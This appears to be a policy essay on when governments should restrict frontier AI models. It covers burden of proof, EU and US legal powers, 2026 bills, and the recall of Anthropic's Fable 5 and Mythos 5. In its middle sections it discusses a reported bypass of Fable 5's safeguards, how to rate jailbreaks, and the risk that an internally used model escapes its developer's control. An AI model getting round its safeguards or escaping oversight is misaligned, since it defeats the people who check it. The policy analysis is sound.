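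Anthropic did rule out the need for the next, stricter level of protection, so it did not treat "we cannot rule it out" as a reason to apply every safeguard at once. The precaution's drawbacks were also fairly small. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computation and wrongly blocked some legitimate questions, but vetted organisations could get exemptions. If Anthropic had waited for proof, people could have used the model without the new protections for as long as the tests took. The company reported that tests take longer as a model approaches a threshold, which is when delay would do the most damage.

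Opus 4 was one of the models that participants could use in the trial by Hong and colleagues that summer. The eight-week trial of 153 people did not measure the effect of Opus 4 separately, and its results were too uncertain to rule out significant help. Its completion rates alone therefore cannot show that the precaution was unnecessary or settle the question that Anthropic had faced before the release.

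Suppose a government sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success on a typical laboratory task. The trial's estimate is a 1.4-fold increase, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 2, the trial can't show whether the model is above or below the threshold, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Officials can't act if they must prove that the model is above the threshold, but they can if the developer must prove that it is below.

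The burden of proof also affects the quality of the evidence. If officials have to prove danger, a developer benefits from small, noisy studies, because an uncertain result lets it release the model. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for a study large enough to give a clear result. Developers also control the model, the usage data and the version without safeguards, which outsiders need for a serious test. These are good reasons to make developers produce most of the evidence.

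If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous one. A regulator that demanded such proof could keep any model off the market indefinitely. Requiring large trials would also be much harder on small developers than on large ones, though shared funding could help. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. The researchers consulted the forum on aspects of the design but gave it no authority over the design.

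A government can avoid demanding impossible proof by specifying what the developer has to show. For example, it could require evidence that a team with stated skills and budget fails to complete the dangerous task using the model without safeguards, or that the upper end of a trial's interval estimate is below the threshold. The developer could instead accept that the model has the capability and show that its safeguards withstand a similar team.

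Like the amount of evidence required, the burden of proof should depend on the action. Officials can reasonably require safeguards like those on Opus 4 whenever the developer can't rule out that the model is above the threshold. Before withdrawing a model that people already depend on, officials should have to show that danger is likely, using evidence from realistic conditions and not only a written test. Publishing weights is irreversible, so the developer should have to make the case for safety first.

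Officials would still need a deadline for checking a developer's evidence. Without one, slow government testing could turn a temporary precaution into a ban that nobody has had to justify, even if the developer has supplied the evidence the rule requires.

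## Which powers exist, and how should a trigger be written into law?

A rule about the burden of proof matters only if officials can stop a developer that fails to meet it. In the European Union, the Commission can order a general-purpose model off the market. American officials have no comparable federal AI statute, only an executive order requesting developers' cooperation and laws that Congress passed for other purposes.

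### What the European Commission can do

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level. The AI Office may then evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also do so without an alert, to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when the provider's documents leave doubts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts.

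The Commission can then request measures from the provider "where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. These range from complying with the Act's basic duties to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

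The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A single laboratory trial might not be enough. For example, the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues were compatible with a doubling of novices' success, but were weak evidence for it. Repeated takeovers of a simulated company network would substantiate a concern, at least about weakly defended companies.

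The article attaches no such test to a withdrawal, even though that is the more drastic measure, so the general requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" has to serve instead. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why safeguards were not enough and why the burden on users was not excessive. The Commission can weigh the model's benefits in that explanation.

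A provider can also avoid an order by negotiating. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before any request. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, so courts have not had time to settle what the phrases mean.

### A threshold with no power behind it

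President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

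This designation doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order states that this section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order therefore sets a capability threshold but no threshold for intervention, and it gives officials no further step to take if they are still worried on day 30.

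The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus, but was poor at hacking, would not meet it.

The order is better on how to use a delay. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Department of Homeland Security must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Without that help, these targets would gain little from a few months' head start.

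The order rules out licensing only under that section, so officials keep their powers under other statutes. Later in June, the government used export controls to restrict two models. No one can enforce the order in court, so a developer could not hold officials to the 30-day limit.

### What the states require

According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. California's law, SB 53, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

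Neither the California law nor the New York law lets an official block a release because of a test result. California's law, SB 53, does have an indirect trigger, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. If the developer has committed in that framework to withhold a model above some threshold, releasing the model anyway is a violation. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the change and its reasons. Such changes can be large, as when Anthropic moved away from its implied promise to pause.

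### Two meanings of "unreasonable risk"

Legislators in both states had earlier passed a stronger rule. California's SB 1047, which the legislature approved in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The ban also covered internal use for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. Late amendments had replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".

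Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's disclosure law.

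"Unreasonable risk" has an established meaning in American tort law. In the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of court decisions, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it. This is close to NTIA's formula, except that NTIA wanted the risk to be substantially greater than the benefit. SB 1047 also used the tort phrase "reasonable care", so a court would probably have read the ban this way and let a developer argue that its model's benefits justified the risk.

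American chemicals law gives the same phrase almost the opposite meaning. Since 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency has had to decide whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk" without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. A legislature that uses the phrase for AI should therefore say whether benefits count. Otherwise, developers will not know until the first lawsuit whether evidence of a model's benefits is relevant.

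### The proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but wanted legislation that would slow development down. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives his five principles as follows:

1. Developers assess risks before public release, and also when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents.
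2. A government agency, or a third party it authorises, tests and audits models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
3. Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
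5. If a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching safety and security, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

The fifth principle combines a capability threshold with a test of safeguards, so a developer can get the block lifted by improving its safeguards. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't think compliance with it should shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points.

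These principles go well beyond the bill Anthropic had circulated in October. Under that draft, according to Business Today, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent danger" of harm above the bill's limits. Evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend the model and that the bill would override some state laws.

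The word "imminent" works poorly in a trigger for biological weapons because judges could read it in two ways. If it means that the harm must be about to happen, a judge would probably not call an epidemic imminent at the rate in Righetti's central estimate, about one a century, however large the expected harm. A judge could also read it to mean that the danger must already exist, which would let the government act much earlier. It would be better for legislators to choose the meaning themselves than to leave it to judges.

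The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. He preferred Amodei's essay. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying that "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that model-by-model regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so companies could continue as before with official approval. Their criticism applies to any rule that relies on evaluations, including one that weighs benefits.

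Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid most of this uncertainty by pausing work on advanced AI first. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the bills, introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, generally define an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the responsible secretary would adjust every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

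The bills would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this partly as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar argue that if superintelligence could end human control, no commercial benefit justifies building it before anyone knows how to regulate it. But the pause would treat harmless large models like dangerous ones. A ban on modification, taken literally, would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to resist a new jailbreak. The bills are unlikely to pass Congress.

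The White House prefers voluntary commitments. In September, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The executive order argues that innovation made the United States the leader in AI and that burdensome regulation would stifle that innovation. Voluntary testing can also start before Congress acts, and companies may share more when officials can't use the information to block a product. But a voluntary scheme depends on every developer cooperating, including one that expects a bad result.

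Some members of Congress want binding duties without such a broad pause. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from regulating how developers build models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which critics found hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

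### The same two models under different triggers

Two hypothetical models show how much a trigger's wording matters. A large general model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, is good at hacking and adds $50 million of expected harm and $12 billion of benefit a year. A small biology model, trained with 10^24 operations, adds $200 million of benefit a year and a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, which is $5 billion of expected harm a year. The table applies each trigger phrase without the other conditions in its law or bill.

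| Trigger | Do benefits count? | Large hacking model | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (Sanders and Casar) | No | Paused | Not covered |
| Classified cyber score (executive order) | No | Designated, but testing is voluntary | Not designated |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" (EU) | Only in choosing the measure | Safeguards, if tests support the concern | Safeguards, if the model is general enough for the Act to cover |
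| "Unreasonable risk" (SB 1047), in the tort sense | Yes | Released | Blocked |
| "Foreseeable and imminent danger" (Anthropic's draft) | No | Probably released | Probably released |

The tort standard of "unreasonable risk" gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the example includes figures that officials rarely have. A law could use compute and capability thresholds to decide which models officials examine, and require them to compare harms and benefits only when deciding whether to restrict a model. For example, it could let the authority restrict a model if the harm averted is likely to outweigh the benefits lost. A ceiling on risk would need a separate clause.

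A law that limits risk also has to specify whether the limit applies to each company or to the whole industry. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions a rule that companies must incur less than 1 percent existential risk a month, and concedes that such assessments are subjective. A 1 percent monthly limit for the whole industry permits a risk of about 11 percent over a year. If five companies may each incur 1 percent a month independently, the total over a year is about 45 percent.

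### What experts want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable (1.46). They opposed thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, by governments alone (−0.42).

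The NSA's threshold does badly on this list. Outsiders can't verify a classified level, nobody can enforce it, and the government need not justify it in public. It may be future-proof, since officials can revise it as models improve. The threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to verify and enforce, and a yearly adjustment would help keep it current. But the experts widely agreed that computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

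Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using computation to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Companies have an interest in avoiding scrutiny, but they may also know better how quickly figures for computation go out of date.

The survey is less useful for deciding where to set a threshold. The experts did not agree on how to justify a specific threshold, and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Schuett and colleagues also caution that asking so much about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

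### Automatic or discretionary, public or secret

An automatic trigger leaves officials no choice once a model crosses the threshold. Developers can predict the result, and a company with political connections can't persuade officials to exempt it. But officials also can't consider a model's particular benefits or a fault in the test. Discretion lets them consider both but makes their decisions less predictable.

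Since milder actions justify lower triggers, a law can combine a short automatic hold with a longer restriction that requires more justification. A high test score could automatically start a 30-day hold on a closed model. The hold would end unless the authority published a finding that the harm prevented by a longer restriction would outweigh the benefits lost. Officials would have to weigh the benefits only for the minority of models they wanted to hold longer.

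What happens when testers miss their deadline matters as much as the trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires government testing before release, because the testers could not block a model and developers could release it if the tests were late. Suppose tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models but testers finish in time for only 70 percent of releases. Even with the power to block, they would stop only 56 percent of dangerous models.

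This default is tolerable for closed models because a government can withdraw them later. Developers should not publish open weights until the tests are complete. There should be a final date, however, after which officials must either justify a restriction or let the developer publish. A government without enough testers could extend that date only by giving specific reasons for each model.

The executive order keeps the testing process secret. There are good reasons to keep at least the test tasks secret, since developers could train a model on published tasks, and a detailed account of a successful attack might help criminals. These reasons don't justify hiding the level of ability that triggers a restriction. The government could publish a description of the dangerous ability and the required success rate, just as schools publish the pass mark without the questions, and let independent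 reviewers with security clearance check the tasks.

### Release or internal use

Many harms can start before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a model used internally may escape its developer's control. If a government blocks release but permits internal use, the developer can still use the model to build a more capable successor, while the public benefits from neither.

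SB 1047 would have covered internal use, as Amodei's principles do. The European power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns the market, so it less obviously applies to a model that a company uses only internally. A rule on internal use is also harder to enforce because customers can't report violations. Embedded evaluators could help, provided the developer can't dismiss them when they find a problem.

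Amodei's waiting period limits how often models can help build their successors. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day period, which would allow 26. None of these periods limits how much each generation can improve. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that progress could still accelerate dramatically. To limit the size of each step, the agency would need to use its power to extend the wait whenever progress reaches a stated amount.

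Officials could permit training up to a checkpoint, test the unfinished model, and let the developer continue if its safeguards are adequate for the capabilities they find, rather than block training based on a forecast.

### Exit, appeal and revision

The proposals set different conditions for ending government intervention. Under the executive order, government access ends after at most 30 days, regardless of the test results. The Sanders and Casar pause ends once the new department is fully staffed and has made its rules, steps that depend on the government, not developers. A hostile or underfunded administration could prolong the pause for years. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a developer could end a block by bringing its safeguards up to the required standard.

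Safeguards make a good exit criterion because the developer can act on them, but some delays have other purposes. If officials are waiting for hospitals to install software fixes, the order should name the share of hospitals that must finish and a date for reviewing progress. The order should also end if a freely available model with the same capability makes the restriction useless.

A developer needs a way to challenge an order, particularly if officials rely on secret evidence. Anthropic's October draft would require a judge's approval before any suspension, which protects developers but takes time when one is about to publish a model's weights. An emergency order could take effect at once and expire after 14 days unless a court extended it. American courts already apply that limit to temporary restraining orders issued without hearing the other side. Without repeating the tests, the judge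 could check whether officials used the right baseline, considered milder measures and gave reasons for their estimates.

Revision, unlike appeal, changes the rule for everyone. The Sanders and Casar bills would change the compute threshold every year, while the Obernolte and Trahan draft would let its auditing and transparency duties expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the law, but if Congress is deadlocked, the powers could lapse just when they are needed. A scheduled review of the threshold avoids that gap if the old level stays in force until officials adopt a new one.

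### Who would apply the trigger?

The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found it in poor condition in November 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

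If five developers each release a frontier model every three months, the centre's whole budget comes to $500,000 per model, even if it does no other work. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would provide $300 million over three years, or about $5 million per model at the same release rate. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. That argument depends on a budget closer to $5 million per model.

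More money would not make the centre independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and funding, which is plausible given how little it has now. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether pressure has changed its findings.

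Private evaluators alone don't solve this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation of their models, but they can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. The October draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. In its June framework, Anthropic recognised this danger and proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

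A law could separate testing from the decision to restrict. The testing centre would have a director with a fixed term, and it would have to publish its scores and methods, except for details that would help an attacker. A politically accountable official would weigh the risk against the benefit, sign the decision and publish the reasons. The White House could still disagree with the testers about whether a risk was worth taking, but it could not secretly change their results.

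## What happened when the US government restricted frontier models in 2026?

American officials restricted frontier models three times between April and July 2026. No law set the conditions for a restriction, so outsiders pieced together the terms from private letters, unnamed sources and the companies' announcements. The government's on-the-record case comes mainly from letters by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

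### The refusal to widen access to Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic wanted to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 120, and unnamed officials said the White House objected. The security worry had some basis. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Every organisation with access is another possible source of a leak. If each independently had a 0.5 percent chance a month of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be about 22 percent with 50 organisations and 45 percent with 120.

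The other worry was computing power. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials including the president's AI adviser David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less of it than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic replied on the record that compute was "not a constraint". Officials could have addressed both worries without a refusal, by asking for stricter security at the new organisations and for a contract that reserved capacity for the government.

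The blogger thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal power to object, but Anthropic complied. He also noted that the European Union was pressing for its key firms to get access, so diplomacy may have played a part in the refusal.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries, over twice as many as the White House had refused five weeks earlier. Each organisation first had to meet security requirements. Anthropic said it had collaborated with the government for several weeks but did not explain what had resolved the White House's objection.

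### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of vetted defenders. Two days later, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

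Accounts of 12 June differ in emphasis. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign person anywhere could have either model.

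Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called Lutnick about the shutdown the letter had caused, Lutnick replied that it was the goal. If that account is right, the directive was meant to withdraw the models completely, even though its text restricted only foreigners.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

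### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" during a preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed on 26 June that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their identities with officials. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners.

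The preview lasted 13 days. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved the release.

### The same five questions for each case

| Question | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a stated threshold? | No | Not on the record; an unnamed official spoke of models at Mythos level or above | Not on the record; an unnamed source spoke of "Mythos-like" capability |
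| What was the baseline? | None stated | None stated by officials; Anthropic compared the findings with other available models | None stated |
| Did officials count lost benefits? | They considered the government's own use; no public estimate for others | No public estimate | No public estimate |
| Was a milder action available? | Yes, security conditions or reserved capacity | Probably, such as sending risky requests to an older model | The preview was fairly mild already; OpenAI could have chosen the partners |
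| What was the exit criterion? | None stated | None in the directive; an unnamed official said the government's systems had to be hardened first | Government approval, on unstated grounds |

Everything in the table that resembles a threshold came from unnamed people, and their phrase is hard to apply. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without producing a complete working exploit on its own. An official could call such a model Mythos-like based on the first result but not the second. thezvi guessed in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that the model would be good but not that close to Mythos.

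The phrase also leaves out safeguards. Fable 5 is at Mythos level if officials judge the underlying model, but perhaps not if they judge what the public can get it to do. The June dispute was largely about which of these mattered.

A White House official told the Wall Street Journal in April that the administration was balancing innovation and security, and another told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in June that President Trump did not want to hurt the industry. These remarks show that officials had benefits in mind as well as risks, but not that anyone estimated the benefits. The recall took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend software. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, the consultant Camille Stewart Gloster said the recall would cut short an early period of experiments in cybersecurity.

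### Was the marginal risk of Fable 5 small?

Anthropic argued that the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. In the demonstration it reviewed, someone asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already public. Anthropic later tested other models on the same code, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

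Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Many of them work for companies that use such models, so they had a stake in the outcome, but they also know what attackers' tools can do.

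Fortune (2026) reported that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, which might happen within weeks.

Anthropic compared the flaws Fable 5 found with the flaws other models could find, while the officials seem to have worried about what the underlying model could do if somebody fully bypassed the safeguards. Both sides could be right, because a harmless bypass may be a sign that a harmful one exists.

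Finding a minor bypass of a model's safeguards is usually weak evidence of a serious hole, meaning one that gives attackers the model's full hacking ability. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of having a serious hole, and testers would find a minor bypass in 90 percent of models with one and 60 percent of models without, since nearly all safeguards have small gaps. Finding a minor bypass then raises the chance of a serious hole only from 5 to about 7 percent. Now suppose the bypass produced an attack that no other available model could manage, and that this would happen with half of the models with a serious hole and 1 percent of the others. The chance of a serious hole would then be about 72 percent.

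This supports Anthropic's complaint that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all releases by every developer. If almost every model meets the condition for a recall, governments can't use that condition to tell dangerous models from safe ones.

Anthropic's comparison does not settle the matter either, because other models can repeat an easy finding without matching Fable 5 on a hard one. The best evidence would come from testing Fable 5 with Amazon's bypass on tasks that older models fail, such as finding subtle flaws in unfamiliar code or taking over a simulated company network. Evaluators could run the same tasks on Mythos 5 and on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic would be right that the bypass added little if Fable 5 scored about as well as the older models, but if it scored nearly as well as Mythos 5, the officials would be right to treat it as Mythos 5 without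 safeguards.

A second test would measure how much work it takes to widen the bypass into a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal bypass after testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If a skilled team starting from Amazon's technique found one in a week, those earlier results would be much less reassuring.

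The official's argument about hardening needs other evidence: which government systems were vulnerable, how many flaws defenders could repair in a few weeks, and whether attackers could soon get the same ability elsewhere. Delay helps more when rivals are far behind. On 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but 24 days later OpenAI claimed that one of its models rivaled Mythos Preview on one benchmark. That model was also under American control, so the delay could still be useful if officials restricted it too.

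The recall's scope undermines the hardening argument. Amazon had reported a bypass of Fable 5 only, but the recall also covered Mythos 5. This took a tool for finding flaws away from the vetted defenders who were meant to repair them, and some of those defenders lost access for two weeks. A directive aimed at hardening would have exempted them from the first day.

The government ran tests, according to a US official who spoke to Axios. Kessler told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risk, not "a phone call". He said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, handled assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Neither account gives a score or names the models used for comparison.

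CAISI's conclusion is also unclear. The official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first round of fixes inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These statements could both be true, since safeguards can be strong by the industry's standards and still fall short of what an agency wants. But a published test report would have let readers check the two accounts, which come from an anonymous official and the company under restriction.

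### The conditions for lifting the controls

Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes the terms Lutnick gave on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

These three commitments describe how Anthropic should behave but set no threshold for how capable or how well protected a model must be. Another developer could make all three and still not know whether its next model would pass. Lutnick had also written on 26 June that he could adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and alter the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

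In practice, the condition seems to have been a technical fix that several agencies accepted. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the model somewhat less useful. Even a block rate this high would be a poor general standard, because an attacker can keep trying. The risk depends on how useful the answers that get through are, and Anthropic says they may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

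The conditions also changed. The first explanation was that the government's systems needed hardening. Days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cited a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough. By the end, officials were approving changes to the safeguards. A company can change its safeguards, but it can do little to harden the government's systems, and nobody can test for an attitude fix.

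On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by the same standard, what criteria it would use to rescind the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). These questions are close to those in the table above, and a government with a written trigger could have answered them the same day.

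Anthropic's proposal for rating bypasses is the closest the episode came to a threshold. It scores each bypass on four criteria: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion measures marginal risk, because the existing tools include weaker AI models.

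Anthropic's draft leaves open how to combine the scores. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria but probably high on the third, since it amounted to one simple request. Averaging the scores would make the technique look moderately serious. Multiplying them would be better, because an easy way to get something attackers already have adds almost no risk. The scale also leaves out benefits and sets no level at which a government should act.

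The Commerce Department could set such a level under its existing rules. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests publishing a control in a temporary category of the export regulations once the department identifies the technical parameters that concern it. Developers would then at least know which models needed a licence.

Kessler expects more rules, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer who refuses to take part therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received, which makes the process less voluntary than the order suggests.

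### The case against the government's actions

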